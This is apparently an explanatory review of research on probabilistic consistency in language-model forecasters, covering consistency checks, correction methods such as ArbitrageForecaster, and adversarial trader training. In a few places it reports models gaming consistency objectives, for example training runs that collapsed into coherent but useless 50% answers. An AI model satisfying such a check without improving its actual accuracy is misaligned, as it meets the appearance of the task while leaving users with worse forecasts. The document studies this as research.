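Longer reasoning made no visible difference to coherence. The two most coherent models used the fewest reasoning tokens, the units of text a model writes while working out an answer. Because those models came from different developers, Potash also compared three wordings of the same question within each model. Answers to the wordings that led to more reasoning were neither more nor less coherent, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.13. Filbry and colleagues found large improvements from turning reasoning on, but all seven of Potash's models were already reasoning. A little reasoning may be enough for a model to apply the rules of probability, while more reasoning doesn't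 make its answers in separate calls agree about the facts.

Potash's estimates of persistent inconsistency are based on 83 measurements from 57 items, so the intervals are wide. The models also ran at different effort settings, with Grok at low, GLM and DeepSeek at high, and the rest at medium.

### Do consistent forecasters get better Brier scores?

Paleka and colleagues compared consistency with accuracy across 15 forecasters built from eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three sizes of Llama 3.1. Some forecasters reasoned in writing before answering. They then excluded every forecaster with a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. This removed the smallest Llama without written reasoning, among others. Including these forecasters would have made the link between consistency and accuracy look stronger than it is among usable ones.

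The table gives the correlation between each inconsistency score and the Brier score. Since lower is better for both, a positive number means that more consistent forecasters were more accurate.

| Check | Arbitrage metric, platform questions | Arbitrage metric, news questions | Frequentist metric, platform questions | Frequentist metric, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cond | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
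| CondCond | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| ExpEvidence | 0.20 | −0.11 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| AndOr | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| All checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

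The best-known correlation, 0.92 for Cond, is the highest of 40 for single checks, so it is probably partly due to luck. At most 14 forecasters remained after the exclusions. With 14, the correlation of −0.36 for Negation has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.75 to 0.21, so it is compatible with no relationship. The interval for all checks together on news questions, using the arbitrage metric, also includes zero, but only just. Both intervals are too narrow, because they treat the same model with and without written reasoning as two independent cases.

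Still, Cond and CondCond did well on both sets of questions and with both metrics, so their results are less likely to be due to chance. They may have done well because a weak forecaster can't pass them just by keeping its answers close to 50%, as it can with Negation.

Consistency and accuracy might be correlated only because more capable models are better at both. To test this, Paleka and colleagues also correlated the Brier scores with error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. The correlations were 0.55 for platform questions and 0.38 for news questions. The correlations for all the consistency checks combined were only slightly higher with the arbitrage metric, at 0.62 and 0.49, but clearly higher with the frequentist metric, at 0.85 and 0.66. Consistency may therefore measure something about forecasting that an exam score doesn't, but the sample is too small to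 establish this. Brier scores are also an imperfect standard for comparing models, since a strong model with an early training cutoff has less information about recent events than a weaker one with a later cutoff.

Andrews and Sarkar found an even closer relationship, with a correlation of 0.91 between their 15 models' rankings on coherence and on Brier score. The Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, and just 32 of the 105 pairs of models differed clearly in accuracy, while 101 differed clearly in coherence. If the relationship held elsewhere, a consistency test could rank models with far fewer questions than an accuracy test.

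Stock returns are a favourable case for finding a link between consistency and accuracy, though. Hardly anyone can predict whether a share will rise tomorrow, so a good score depends mainly on giving sensible frequencies to overlapping ranges, and a model that does this will be nearly coherent. In politics, by contrast, a forecaster can give perfectly coherent probabilities while knowing nothing about the candidates. Some of the models may also have seen the outcomes in training, which would distort their Brier scores. And Paleka and colleagues cite a 2023 study of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, that found little or no correlation between accuracy and consistency under paraphrase.

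### Which of a model's answers to doubt

A user who has already chosen a forecaster still needs to know which of its answers to doubt. In all seven models tested on Potash's items, which have known correct probabilities, inconsistent answers were also less accurate. The rank correlation between the size of the residual and the error of the direct answer ranged from 0.40 for Haiku to 0.62 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Direct answers with a residual above 0.5 had errors 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as those of answers with a residual of at most 0.1, though the ratios for GPT and Opus rest on only two and four inconsistent cases, respectively.

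Part of this relationship is a mathematical necessity. Let d be the model's direct answer, c the answer combined from its other probabilities, and t the truth, all in log-odds. Then

|d − c| ≤ |d − t| + |c − t|.

This is the triangle inequality, so it holds regardless of how language models behave. The distance between two points can't exceed the length of a detour through a third. If the two answers are 0.5 apart, their errors must add up to at least 0.5, so at least one is wrong by 0.25 or more.

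A large gap between the two answers is some evidence that the direct answer is the one in error, though the inequality alone doesn't establish this. If the two answers had independent, normally distributed errors of the same typical size, the size of the gap would have a correlation of about 0.46 with the size of the direct answer's error, because that error is one of the two that produce the gap. The comparison with Potash's figures is rough, because those are rank correlations and this is an ordinary one. But much of the observed relationship could arise this way, without consistency being a sign of deeper understanding.

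The same arithmetic shows how much inconsistency must worsen Brier scores. If the probabilities for an event and its negation miss 100% by g, their distances from the true probabilities add up to at least g. The average squared distance is then at least g²/4, and the expected Brier score is higher than the true probabilities would earn by that same average. Two forecasts of 60% miss by 0.2, which adds at least 0.01 to the score. That is half the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in the early ForecastBench round, so large inconsistencies reduce accuracy by a meaningful amount. An inconsistency of two percentage points may add as little as 0.0001, so any link between accuracy and inconsistencies that small must come from something else.

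The residual is a useful warning because it is available on the day of the forecast and identifies answers that deserve a second look. It doesn't show which number to correct, and in Potash's data the better answer differed by model. When Gemini's direct and combined answers were more than 0.5 apart, the combined answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time. For Haiku the figure was 28%, so replacing its direct answers with the combined ones would usually have made them worse.

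Occasionally, a wrong answer can be traced to a specific mistake. One item described 300 batteries and asked how likely a battery would be to hold its charge if it were put on the slow charger regardless of which production line it came from. The right answer was 0.605, but DeepSeek answered 0.6735, even though it answered all the component questions correctly. Its figure was 132 out of 196, the success rate among batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly. Those came mostly from the older line, whose batteries did better in this item. DeepSeek had given the success rate under the technicians' choices instead of the rate expected if the production line didn't affect which charger was used. GLM made the same mistake about fast charging.

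### Coherence in human forecasters

Psychologists looked for a link between coherence and accuracy long before language models existed, but at first they didn't find one. Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, attribute the early failures to small samples and mismatched scoring. Unlike the accuracy scores, the coherence scores let opposite errors cancel, so someone whose probabilities added up to 120% on one topic and 80% on the next would have looked perfectly coherent.

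Later studies found a link between coherence and accuracy. Collins and colleagues cite evidence that superforecasters score higher than other forecasters on tests of coherence. In *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superforecasters*, Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025) developed a questionnaire that tests how well people apply probability rules, such as those for combined events and negations. In three forecasting tournaments, people who scored higher made more accurate forecasts. The scores also explained differences in accuracy better than any other personal or demographic measure the researchers used, though they may still be only a modest predictor.

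Researchers have used the link to improve group forecasts by giving coherent people more weight in the average. In experiments by Karvetski and colleagues, which Collins and colleagues reanalysed, 58 students judged four related statements on each of 60 topics. On one topic, the statements were that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the Moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. The students saw each topic's statements far apart in one experiment and together in the other.

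Each person's weight depends on the distance between their answers and the nearest coherent ones. Suppose someone gives 0.5 to Armstrong, 0.4 to Aldrin and 0.6 to either man. The first two add up to 0.9, not 0.6, so the nearest coherent answers are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.7, at a straight-line distance of about 0.17. One common formula gives this person a weight of e^(−β × distance), compared with 1 for somebody fully coherent. The organiser chooses β, and a higher β penalises incoherence more. The weight is 0.84 when β is 1, 0.18 when β is 10, and almost zero when β is 100.

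Collins and colleagues found that such weights made group judgments more accurate, both on the general-knowledge questions and on statistical problems that another study had given to 2,858 people. They first replaced everyone's answers with the nearest coherent ones, so the improvement came from the weights alone. Very harsh weighting sometimes reduced accuracy, as one would expect when a few people's mistakes no longer cancel out against everyone else's. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* tested the approach on real forecasts, using nearly half a million probability estimates about the 2008 American presidential election from some 16,000 people. Weighting people by their likely credibility gave more accurate results than the same method without weights.

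Collins and colleagues give two reasons why coherent answers tend to be more accurate. In a statistical problem, the right answer follows from the rules of probability, so breaking the rules directly causes errors. On a factual question, coherence only suggests that a person knows the answer. Someone who knows who walked on the Moon first will find it easy to answer four related questions consistently, while someone who is guessing will not. Potash's items are mostly statistical problems, because the records contain everything a model needs to calculate the answer. Forecasting questions are mostly of the factual kind, so Potash's correlations may overstate how well the same test would work on them.

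The human results may not apply to machines, for two further reasons. Collins and colleagues found that coherence on one task was only a limited predictor of accuracy on another. People and models may also be incoherent for different reasons. Ho and colleagues' questionnaire partly measures whether a person understands probability. Filbry and colleagues' models understood the rules well enough to follow them within a conversation but still broke them across conversations, so incoherence is weaker evidence about a model's competence than about a person's.

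### What a failed or a passed check tells us

If a check's questions are properly matched, failing it proves that at least one forecast is wrong, but not that the forecaster is poor overall. A failure is a good reason to distrust the answers involved, but a weaker reason to distrust the whole system. Leela Chess Zero, for example, plays chess far better than any human but still contradicts itself. When Fluri and colleagues gave it eight times as much search, its contradictions fell by a factor of between 3 and 6.6, but some remained.

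Passing a consistency check doesn't limit how wrong a model's answers can be. When Potash's models gave answers that were consistent to within 0.1, their direct answers were still off by 0.21 to 0.41 on average, or about 5 to 10 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. Much of that error comes from items that describe evidence in words. A model that takes "usually" to mean 90%, when the hidden figure is 75%, can make the same mistake in every answer and remain consistent.

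Passing a consistency check is stronger evidence that a forecast is good when fewer bad forecasts pass it too. Suppose half of a system's forecasts are good, and 90% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones pass a check. Out of 100 forecasts, 45 good ones and 30 bad ones pass, so a pass raises the chance that a forecast is good from 50% to 60%. The other 5 good ones and 20 bad ones fail, so a failure lowers the chance to 20%. Bad forecasts can pass simple negation checks more easily than checks that use conditional questions, which is an argument for using conditional questions. Nobody has yet measured these pass rates for real forecasting questions.

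## Can inconsistent forecasts be corrected after they are made?

Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and, in a separate session, a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Anyone who wins by 5% has also won by 1%, so the larger margin can't be more likely. Yuan and colleagues use this example to show that finding an inconsistency is easier than fixing it. Setting both forecasts to 40% or both to 50% would make them consistent, but someone who has only the two numbers has no reason to prefer either correction.

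A natural compromise is to change the forecasts as little as possible. Measured by straight-line distance, the nearest consistent pair is 45% and 45%. Predd, Seiringer and colleagues (2009) proved a general result in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* that supports this approach. They showed that moving an incoherent set of forecasts to the nearest coherent set lowers its total squared error in every possible outcome.

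### A better total whatever happens

The table shows the squared errors for the two margins, with the 1% margin first in each sum.

| Outcome | Forecasts of 0.40 and 0.50 | Both corrected to 0.45 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins by 5% or more | 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61 | 0.3025 + 0.3025 = 0.605 | 0.005 |
| Wins by at least 1% but less than 5% | 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61 | 0.3025 + 0.2025 = 0.505 | 0.105 |
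| Wins by less than 1%, or loses | 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41 | 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.405 | 0.005 |

The smallest improvement, 0.005, is the squared distance that the forecasts moved, 0.05² + 0.05². This follows from the same geometry as de Finetti's theorem. Let p be the original forecasts, c the nearest coherent ones, and w the outcome, written as a list of ones and zeros. Then

|w − p|² = |w − c|² + |c − p|² + 2(w − c)·(c − p).

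The last term can't be negative, as the proof of that theorem showed. So the original error |w − p|² is larger than the corrected error |w − c|² by at least |c − p|².

De Finetti had already studied the case of squared error. Predd and colleagues extended the result to every continuous proper scoring rule, using a measure of distance that matches the rule. They also proved the converse, that no other set of forecasts does at least as well as a coherent set in every outcome.

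For the logarithmic score, the guaranteed improvement equals the arbitrage metric, which is the profit a trader is sure to make by correcting the prices. In the election example, the trader would also move both forecasts to about 0.45 and earn at least 0.010.

The theorem guarantees an improvement on the original forecasts, but it doesn't show that the nearest coherent forecasts are the best ones. In an example from Predd and colleagues, a forecaster gives 0.95 to one event and 0.55 to a broader event that must happen whenever the first does. Replacing these with 0.6 and 0.9 lowers the total error in every outcome, and so does replacing them with the nearest coherent forecasts, 0.75 and 0.75. If only the broader event happens, 0.6 and 0.9 score much better than the nearest pair (an error of 0.37 against 0.625), but they score slightly worse in the other two outcomes, so choosing between the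 pairs takes some knowledge of the events.

### Why one answer can get worse

A lower total squared error is of little use to a person who asked only about the 1% margin. If the candidate loses, the correction raises the squared error on that question from 0.16 to 0.2025. The total still falls because the forecast for the 5% margin improves by slightly more. If the candidate wins by 5% or more, the forecast for the 5% margin gets worse instead.

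The same problem arises if we judge the forecasts by the real probabilities instead of the outcome. Moving a forecast from 0.40 to 0.45 improves its expected score only if the real probability is above 0.425, the midpoint. In one case that Yuan and colleagues consider, the real probabilities are 0.50 for the 1% margin and 0.40 for the 5% margin, and the correction improves both forecasts. In the other, the probabilities are 0.40 and 0.30, so the forecast for the 1% margin was exactly right and the correction makes it worse.

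This matters in practice because forecasters do worse on some kinds of question than on others. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-5.1 forecast questions from ForecastBench along with their negations. Its Brier score was 0.1517 on the original questions but 0.1765 on the negated ones. Suppose we correct each pair by averaging the direct forecast with the one its negation implies. The score of such an average equals the average of the two scores minus a quarter of the squared gap between the forecasts. The mean squared gap was 0.0468, so the corrected score would be about

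(0.1517 + 0.1765)/2 − 0.0468/4 = 0.1524.

The average score over the original questions and their negations would improve from 0.164 to 0.152, as the theorem requires. But all of the improvement would be on the negations, which nobody had asked about until the researchers wrote them, and the original questions would score slightly worse.

The guarantee matters more to someone who needs the whole set of forecasts, such as an insurer who sells cover on several related events. It also helps when combining many people's forecasts. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* deals with panels of human judges, who often give a higher probability to two events both happening than to one of them happening. In one hypothetical example, a judge gives an event a probability of zero but gives 0.6 to that event and another both happening. Averaging this judge's forecasts with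 the rest of the panel's can still produce an incoherent result. The coherent approximation principle instead selects the coherent forecasts closest to everything the judges said, even if some of them answered only some of the questions.

### ArbitrageForecaster

Paleka and colleagues built this kind of correction into a program called ArbitrageForecaster. When a user gives it a question, the program writes the related questions for a check, such as the question's negation, and asks an ordinary forecaster each question separately. It then calculates the prices to which a trader would move these forecasts, returns the corrected forecast for the user's question, and discards the others.

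The program can apply several checks in a row. It gives the running forecast more weight each time, because that forecast already combines several answers. Suppose the forecaster gives 0.5 to a question and 0.6 to a paraphrase, and the program combines them into 0.55. If another paraphrase then gets 0.7, averaging 0.55 and 0.7 equally in log-odds would give 0.63. Counting the 0.55 twice gives 0.60, the same as combining all three answers at once.

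The corrected forecasts are not guaranteed to pass the check. Suppose the forecaster gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to its paraphrase, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. When the program is asked the original question, it combines 0.5 with 0.6 and answers 0.55. When it is asked the paraphrase, it writes a new paraphrase, combines 0.6 with 0.7, and answers 0.65, which is still ten percentage points from its first answer.

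The recursive version reduces this gap by correcting its corrected answers again. In the second round, it combines 0.55 and 0.65 and answers the original question with 0.60. Each round brings in one more paraphrase, so the answers to a question and its paraphrase eventually depend on nearly the same forecasts. Paleka and colleagues proved that if the answers settle over the rounds at values other than 0 and 1, the trader's profit on the check shrinks to zero. They didn't prove that the answers will settle, and they assumed that the program always writes the same related questions for a given question.

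Recursion is also expensive. One round with all ten checks takes 49 calls to a language model for each question, and every further round multiplies that by 49. Paleka and colleagues estimated that, with the cheap model GPT-4o-mini, each question would cost about 2 cents for one round and $2,500 for four. Recursion on the conditional checks would also produce questions that are conditional on a conditional, which have no meaning in probability theory. The researchers therefore tried four rounds of Negation, of Paraphrase, and of the two combined. They also applied ExpEvidence, the check that splits a forecast into cases, up to four times in a row with a new related question each time.

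The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini on questions from news articles. All columns except the last show the average arbitrage metric, and lower is better in every column.

| Correction | Negation | Paraphrase | Cond | All ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation, four rounds | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.131 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase, four rounds | 0.024 | 0.002 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
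| Negation and Paraphrase, four rounds | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.077 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| ExpEvidence, four times | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

The program became much more consistent on the checks it used for correction. Four rounds of Negation cut the share of negation pairs that failed from 43% to 9%, but they also doubled the average violation on Cond, raised the failure rate on And from 20% to 65%, and made the forecasts less accurate.

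A likely explanation is that GPT-4o-mini, like GPT-5.1, forecasts negated questions less well than ordinary ones. Using a bad forecast to correct a good one then adds error to the good one. This would be especially harmful for And and Cond, where the program has to negate a question that already combines two events.

Paraphrase and ExpEvidence did improve the Brier score, by 0.010 and 0.012. Paleka and colleagues had expected ExpEvidence to help in general, because it makes the forecaster consider a related event and then uses a strict rule to account for it. But they concluded that none of the corrections reliably improved accuracy or consistency on other checks. Applying ExpEvidence once lowered the score to 0.172, and applying it three more times did not lower it further. The gain might come simply from averaging several forecasts, which tends to cancel random errors whether or not the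 questions are logically related.

### Using the reasons behind the forecasts

Both the nearest-point correction and ArbitrageForecaster use only the numbers. Yuan and colleagues argue that this discards the most useful information, because a language model can also write out its reasoning for each number. The reasoning for the 40% forecast might cover the candidate's nomination and disputes within the party, while the reasoning for the 50% forecast might cover the economy and the polls. Somebody who read both could judge which forecast left out more, or make a new one from all the evidence.

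Their method has three stages. First, Claude Opus 4.7 writes a cluster of questions related to the user's question. These cover its negation, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain of nested events, such as wins by larger and larger margins. Including the original question, clusters average about seven questions.

GPT-5.1 then searches the web and forecasts each question separately. It gives a probability for each question, a short explanation, up to five reasons for each side, and the main uncertainties.

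In the last stage, a smaller open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, reads all the questions, probabilities and explanations in the cluster. It is then prompted to answer only "yes" or "no" to whether a particular event will happen. The corrected forecast is its probability for "yes" divided by the sum of its probabilities for "yes" and "no". The researchers trained this model for the task and left GPT-5.1 unchanged. An earlier system from the same lab, *AIA Forecaster* (2025), also used a supervising model to reconcile differing forecasts, but only forecasts of the same event.

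Training minimises a loss with three parts:

loss = 0.33 × squared error + 0.34 × squared change from GPT-5.1's forecasts + 0.33 × inconsistency.

The squared error covers only the original ForecastBench questions, whose outcomes are known. The consistency penalty and the penalty for changing GPT-5.1's forecasts also cover the questions that Claude wrote. The penalty for changes keeps the small model from satisfying the consistency penalty with arbitrary numbers.

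The inconsistency part uses squared gaps for negations and sets of alternatives, and plain gaps multiplied by five for nested events. The election forecasts of 0.40 and 0.50 would add 5 × 0.10 = 0.50, while forecasts of 0.6 for an event and 0.6 for its negation would add only 0.2² = 0.04. The training averages these amounts over the relations. The weights are a design choice, and they penalize even small errors on nested events heavily.

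### The test on ForecastBench

Yuan and colleagues trained the small model on ForecastBench questions that were released between March 2025 and February 2026 and resolved before March 2026. They tested it on 1,587 questions released between 10 May and 5 July 2026, after the release of both models. The 243 questions from prediction markets counted for half of the score, and the 1,344 from databases counted for the other half. The results for the full method are averages over three training runs.

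GPT-5.1's Brier score fell from 0.152 to 0.138, an improvement of 9.3%. The typical gap between 100% and the sum of its forecasts for an event and its negation shrank from about 22 percentage points to about 7. Its forecasts for negated questions improved more, by 20%, and became almost as accurate as those for the original questions.

The table compares the full method with alternatives and with versions that lack one component. Each figure is the change from GPT-5.1's original forecasts, and negative numbers are improvements.

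| Method | Brier score | Errors on negations and alternatives | Errors on nested events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Without the consistency penalty | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Ten runs of the same question in place of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| Plain average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Untrained GPT-5.1 in place of the small model | −5.8% | −18% | −2% |
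| Move to the nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Without GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the numbers consistent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The reasoning made the largest difference to accuracy. Without it, the small model could still make the forecasts consistent, but they were no more accurate than those from the plain geometric correction. The full method was more accurate than both, and both differences are statistically significant.

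The last row shows that making forecasts consistent can also make them less accurate. GPT-5.1 received the questions, its earlier probabilities and the exact constraints, but not its earlier reasoning. It satisfied every constraint but made the original forecasts worse. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it guarantees only that total accuracy won't fall, and only when the forecasts are moved to the nearest coherent ones, which GPT-5.1 didn't have to choose.

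Most of the gain in accuracy seems to come from training a model to weigh several pieces of reasoning about an event, whether or not they were written for different questions, rather than from making the forecasts more consistent. Removing the consistency penalty did not significantly change accuracy (p = 0.70), and neither did replacing the related questions with repeated runs of the same one (p = 0.78). Even the plain average of ten runs was not significantly less accurate than the full method (p = 0.21).

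Improving accuracy may also make forecasts more consistent. When Yuan and colleagues trained the small model without a consistency penalty, its errors on negations and alternatives still fell by half. Real probabilities are coherent, so forecasts contradict each other less as they get closer to them. Adding the penalty and the related questions removed most of the remaining errors without measurably reducing accuracy.

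Yuan and colleagues also checked whether the small model had merely learned to be more or less cautious. Pulling the forecasts in each cluster towards their average lowered the Brier score by only 0.9%, and pushing every forecast further from 50% raised it by 1.7%, so neither adjustment could explain the result.

### Limits of the method

The correction works only when someone has already identified how the questions are related, and it handles only negations, sets of alternatives and nested events. It does not cover conditional questions, although the checks on those questions, Cond and CondCond, were the most closely linked to accuracy in the study by Paleka and colleagues. It also does not cover loose relations, such as a recession making a government's defeat more likely without guaranteeing it. Yuan and colleagues suggest adding such relations and training another model to find them.

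Cluster size is another constraint. The small model has to read the reasoning for every question in a cluster at once, and the researchers did not try large clusters because of the cost and running time. A bank or government might have hundreds of forecasts about the same economy. Correcting them in clusters of seven would leave contradictions between clusters, much as ArbitrageForecaster's answers to two paraphrases can disagree. Each answer also takes about seven forecasts instead of one, though a plain average of ten runs takes more.

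The evidence comes from a backtest of one forecaster on one benchmark. The researchers restricted GPT-5.1's searches to pages dated before each question's release and blocked prediction markets, but date filters can let later information through. A leak would help the original forecasts too, but it might help the corrected ones more because they draw on seven searches. The p-values may also be too small, because many of the database questions differ only in their deadlines and the significance tests treat them as independent.

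Two of the four researchers, Kate Yuan and Rohan Alur, belong to AIA Labs, part of the investment firm Bridgewater Associates. Alur is also at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as are Manish Raghavan and Devavrat Shah. According to Bridgewater's page *AIA Labs*, the lab is building an "artificial investor" meant to match or exceed human experts. Bridgewater therefore has a commercial interest in better forecasts, but the researchers also published the comparisons showing how little of the accuracy gain depends on consistency.

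## Can a model be trained to be consistent without losing accuracy?

The corrections in the previous section don't change the forecaster, so it will contradict itself again on the next set of questions. Training could change the model so that its first answers already agree with each other. In principle this need not reduce accuracy, because real probabilities are coherent and a perfectly accurate forecaster would pass every check. But a model can become consistent more easily than it can become accurate, for example by answering 50% to everything, and such shortcuts do emerge in training. The experiments so far suggest that the training works if it also scores the model against known answers.

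### Why predicting text leaves contradictions behind

A language model first learns by predicting the next words in an enormous body of text. Dragonevskiy proved that, in a simple case, a model that did this perfectly would still contradict itself. Suppose half of the texts come from an author who asserts a claim and half from an author who denies it. Each is consistent, but the first writes 80% of the time in a formal style and 20% in a chatty one, while the second does the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a formal text comes from the first author is

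0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

A perfect predictor would therefore give the claim a probability of 80% when asked formally and 20% when asked chattily. A trader could buy a share from it for 20 cents in one session, sell the share back for 80 cents in another, and keep 60 cents whether or not the claim is true. In general, if the authors use their favoured styles a fraction (1 + ρ)/2 of the time, the two prices differ by ρ.

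The model's answers within one style are coherent. When asked formally, it gives 80% to the claim and 20% to its negation, because a weighted average of two coherent authors' probabilities is also coherent. The contradiction appears only when someone compares answers across styles. Training on text never makes this comparison, because it scores each prediction in its own context. More data or a larger model would move the answers in the two styles closer to 80% and 20%, not closer to each other.

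In the training text, a formal style makes the first author more likely, so a model that takes style into account is reasoning correctly. Dragonevskiy accepts this but argues that style stops being evidence once people use the model to get answers. Users choose the tone or language of a question for their own reasons, and the length of a river doesn't depend on how formally someone asks about it. The model can't learn this from the text, because nothing there marks which wordings users will treat as equivalent. On this view, the fault is that training rewards imitating authors rather than answering questions.

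The reply is convincing when two wordings plainly mean the same thing. It is weaker when the wording carries information, as in a question about whether an "embattled" minister will resign. The theorem also doesn't show how much of chat models' inconsistency arises this way, because it concerns a perfect predictor of an invented set of texts, and developers train chat models further after the text-prediction stage.

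Dragonevskiy looked for the effect in four small chat models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The models answered questions on topics such as capitals and mountain heights, posed as yes-or-no questions in Russian and true-or-false questions in English. Within one format, the typical inconsistency was small enough that the project should have ended there under a rule set in advance. A later analysis of the same data found larger gaps between the formats. A trader betting on the difference would make a guaranteed profit averaging 0.151 per unit staked against the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, 0.021 against the 3-billion version, and 0.064 against the 7-billion version.

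The 7-billion model was almost perfectly consistent about capitals, but its median violation on river lengths was 0.48. A trader can make at most 0.5 from a pair of contradictory answers, so the model assigned probabilities close to 1 to two incompatible answers. This fits the theorem, though Dragonevskiy acknowledges that finding a matching pattern afterwards does not test it.

### Penalties, rewards and adversaries

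Andrews proposes adding a fixed penalty to the training objective, equal to the profit of the best Dutch book against the model's answers. The linear program described earlier can calculate this profit without outcomes or human judgments.

The trader's stakes determine how the penalty changes the model. If the trader's best stake on an event is bᵢ, a small rise in that event's price changes the guaranteed profit by −bᵢ per unit. Training to reduce the profit therefore raises the prices of events the trader buys and lowers the prices of events the trader sells, as trading would in a real market. With forecasts of 0.6 for an event and 0.6 for its negation, the best stakes are −0.5 and −0.5, so the penalty pushes both forecasts down equally, even if one of them was right.

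Andrews suggests wording each problem in several ways and penalising contradictions between the answers. This would target the fault in the two-author example, because training would compare answers across contexts. Andrews has not trained a model this way.

Training on a fixed set of questions may do little for a model that is already nearly coherent. When Andrews and Sarkar tested GPT-OSS-120B, the sure profit reached 0.001 per unit staked in 48 of 100 cases, 0.005 in 15 and 0.01 in only six. Most questions would therefore produce almost no penalty. Andrews suggests having a second model write new problems based on the first model's earlier results, so that training concentrates on the first model's weak points.

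Another option is to reward consistency alongside accuracy. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, start from a weakness in training on outcomes. Suppose the best estimate of whether SpaceX would complete an orbital flight by June 2024 was 60%. Because the flight succeeded, a forecast of 100% earns the highest reward, even if the model has no good reason for such confidence. Over thousands of varied questions, these errors would balance out. But many important events, such as presidential elections, are rare, and training repeats the same questions. After enough repetitions, forecasts can drift towards 0% and 100%.

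Lee and colleagues propose extra rewards for good reasoning, as judged by another model, and for correct answers to related questions. For an election, the related questions might be whether a candidate will lead the polls in October or whether two candidates will form an alliance. A model that had only guessed the winner would probably answer them badly. This is a looser kind of consistency than Andrews's, because the questions have common causes but no strict logical relation. Somebody also still has to find out the answers. Lee and colleagues also consider choosing the related questions with hindsight, by asking about events that turned out to matter, but such questions could reveal the outcome, as questions written from old news can.

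Lee and colleagues also suggest using a model's later forecast as the training target for its earlier one, since the later forecast draws on more news. This would provide a training signal even for questions that never resolve clearly, such as whether ChatGPT has been good for English teaching. However, the model would also learn any mistakes in the later forecast. They did not train a forecaster to test any of these proposals.

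### Training against a trader

Dragonevskiy trained a model for consistency with a trader as its opponent. The model answered related questions, the trader placed the most profitable bets against the answers, and the model's training loss included the trader's profit. At first the trader was a formula. When the model gave a statement probability p and its negation probability q, the trader earned |p + q − 1|/2. When the model was given the same statement in two formats, the trader earned half the difference between the two answers.

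In the first experiment, Dragonevskiy trained the smallest Qwen model four times on facts with known answers, and another four times on the same facts with the trader added. The second experiment added a calibration term, which charges the model for being wrong about the statements the trader bets on:

loss = error on facts + 0.3 × trader's profit + 0.5 × (p − t)²,

where t is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. A model that answers 50% to everything gives the trader no profit on these bets, but it now pays 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 for each such statement. The table shows averages over the runs. The last column covers questions that require a chain of comparisons, such as working out who is oldest from a series of pairs.

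| Training | Negation violation | Profit between formats | Accuracy on facts | Accuracy on chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 | 55% | 73% |
| Facts only, first experiment (4 runs) | 0.331 | 0.094 | 86% | 95% |
| Facts and trader (4 runs) | 0.003 | 0.043 | 79% | 70% |
| Facts only, second experiment (10 runs) | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83% | 94% |
| Facts, trader and calibration term (10 runs) | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 85% | 91% |

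Adding the trader reduced negation violations more than a hundredfold. Accuracy on chains averaged 70%, but it varied widely between runs. Two of the four runs collapsed into coherent but useless answers and did no better than chance on chains. The best run scored 97.5% on chains and 85.5% on facts, about as well as models trained on facts alone.

With the calibration term, one run out of ten clearly got worse and another scored 84% on chains, just below the 85% pass mark. The calibration term may not be the only reason the other runs did better. In the second experiment, Dragonevskiy also saved the model every 200 steps and kept the version that did best on a separate set of facts and bets, which would rescue some runs that collapsed late. Like the calibration term, this method relies on known answers.

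To separate the effects of the trader and the calibration term, Dragonevskiy retrained the model with the calibration term but without the trader. Negation violations fell from 0.282 to 0.118, since a model that learns the right probabilities for a statement and its negation will also make them add up to 100%. The trader caused the remaining fall to 0.0015. The calibration term did not improve consistency between formats, where the sure profit was 0.137, slightly above the 0.116 for facts-only training, so the improvement there came entirely from the trader.

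Instead of training the model, one can move its answers to the nearest coherent ones, which takes less compute. On the untrained Qwen model, this raised accuracy from 52.7% to 61.2% for pairs of a statement and its negation, but lowered it from 50.0% to 46.8% for pairs that differed only in format. This drop is compatible with the theorem of Predd and colleagues, which guarantees a smaller total squared error but not more answers on the right side of 50%.

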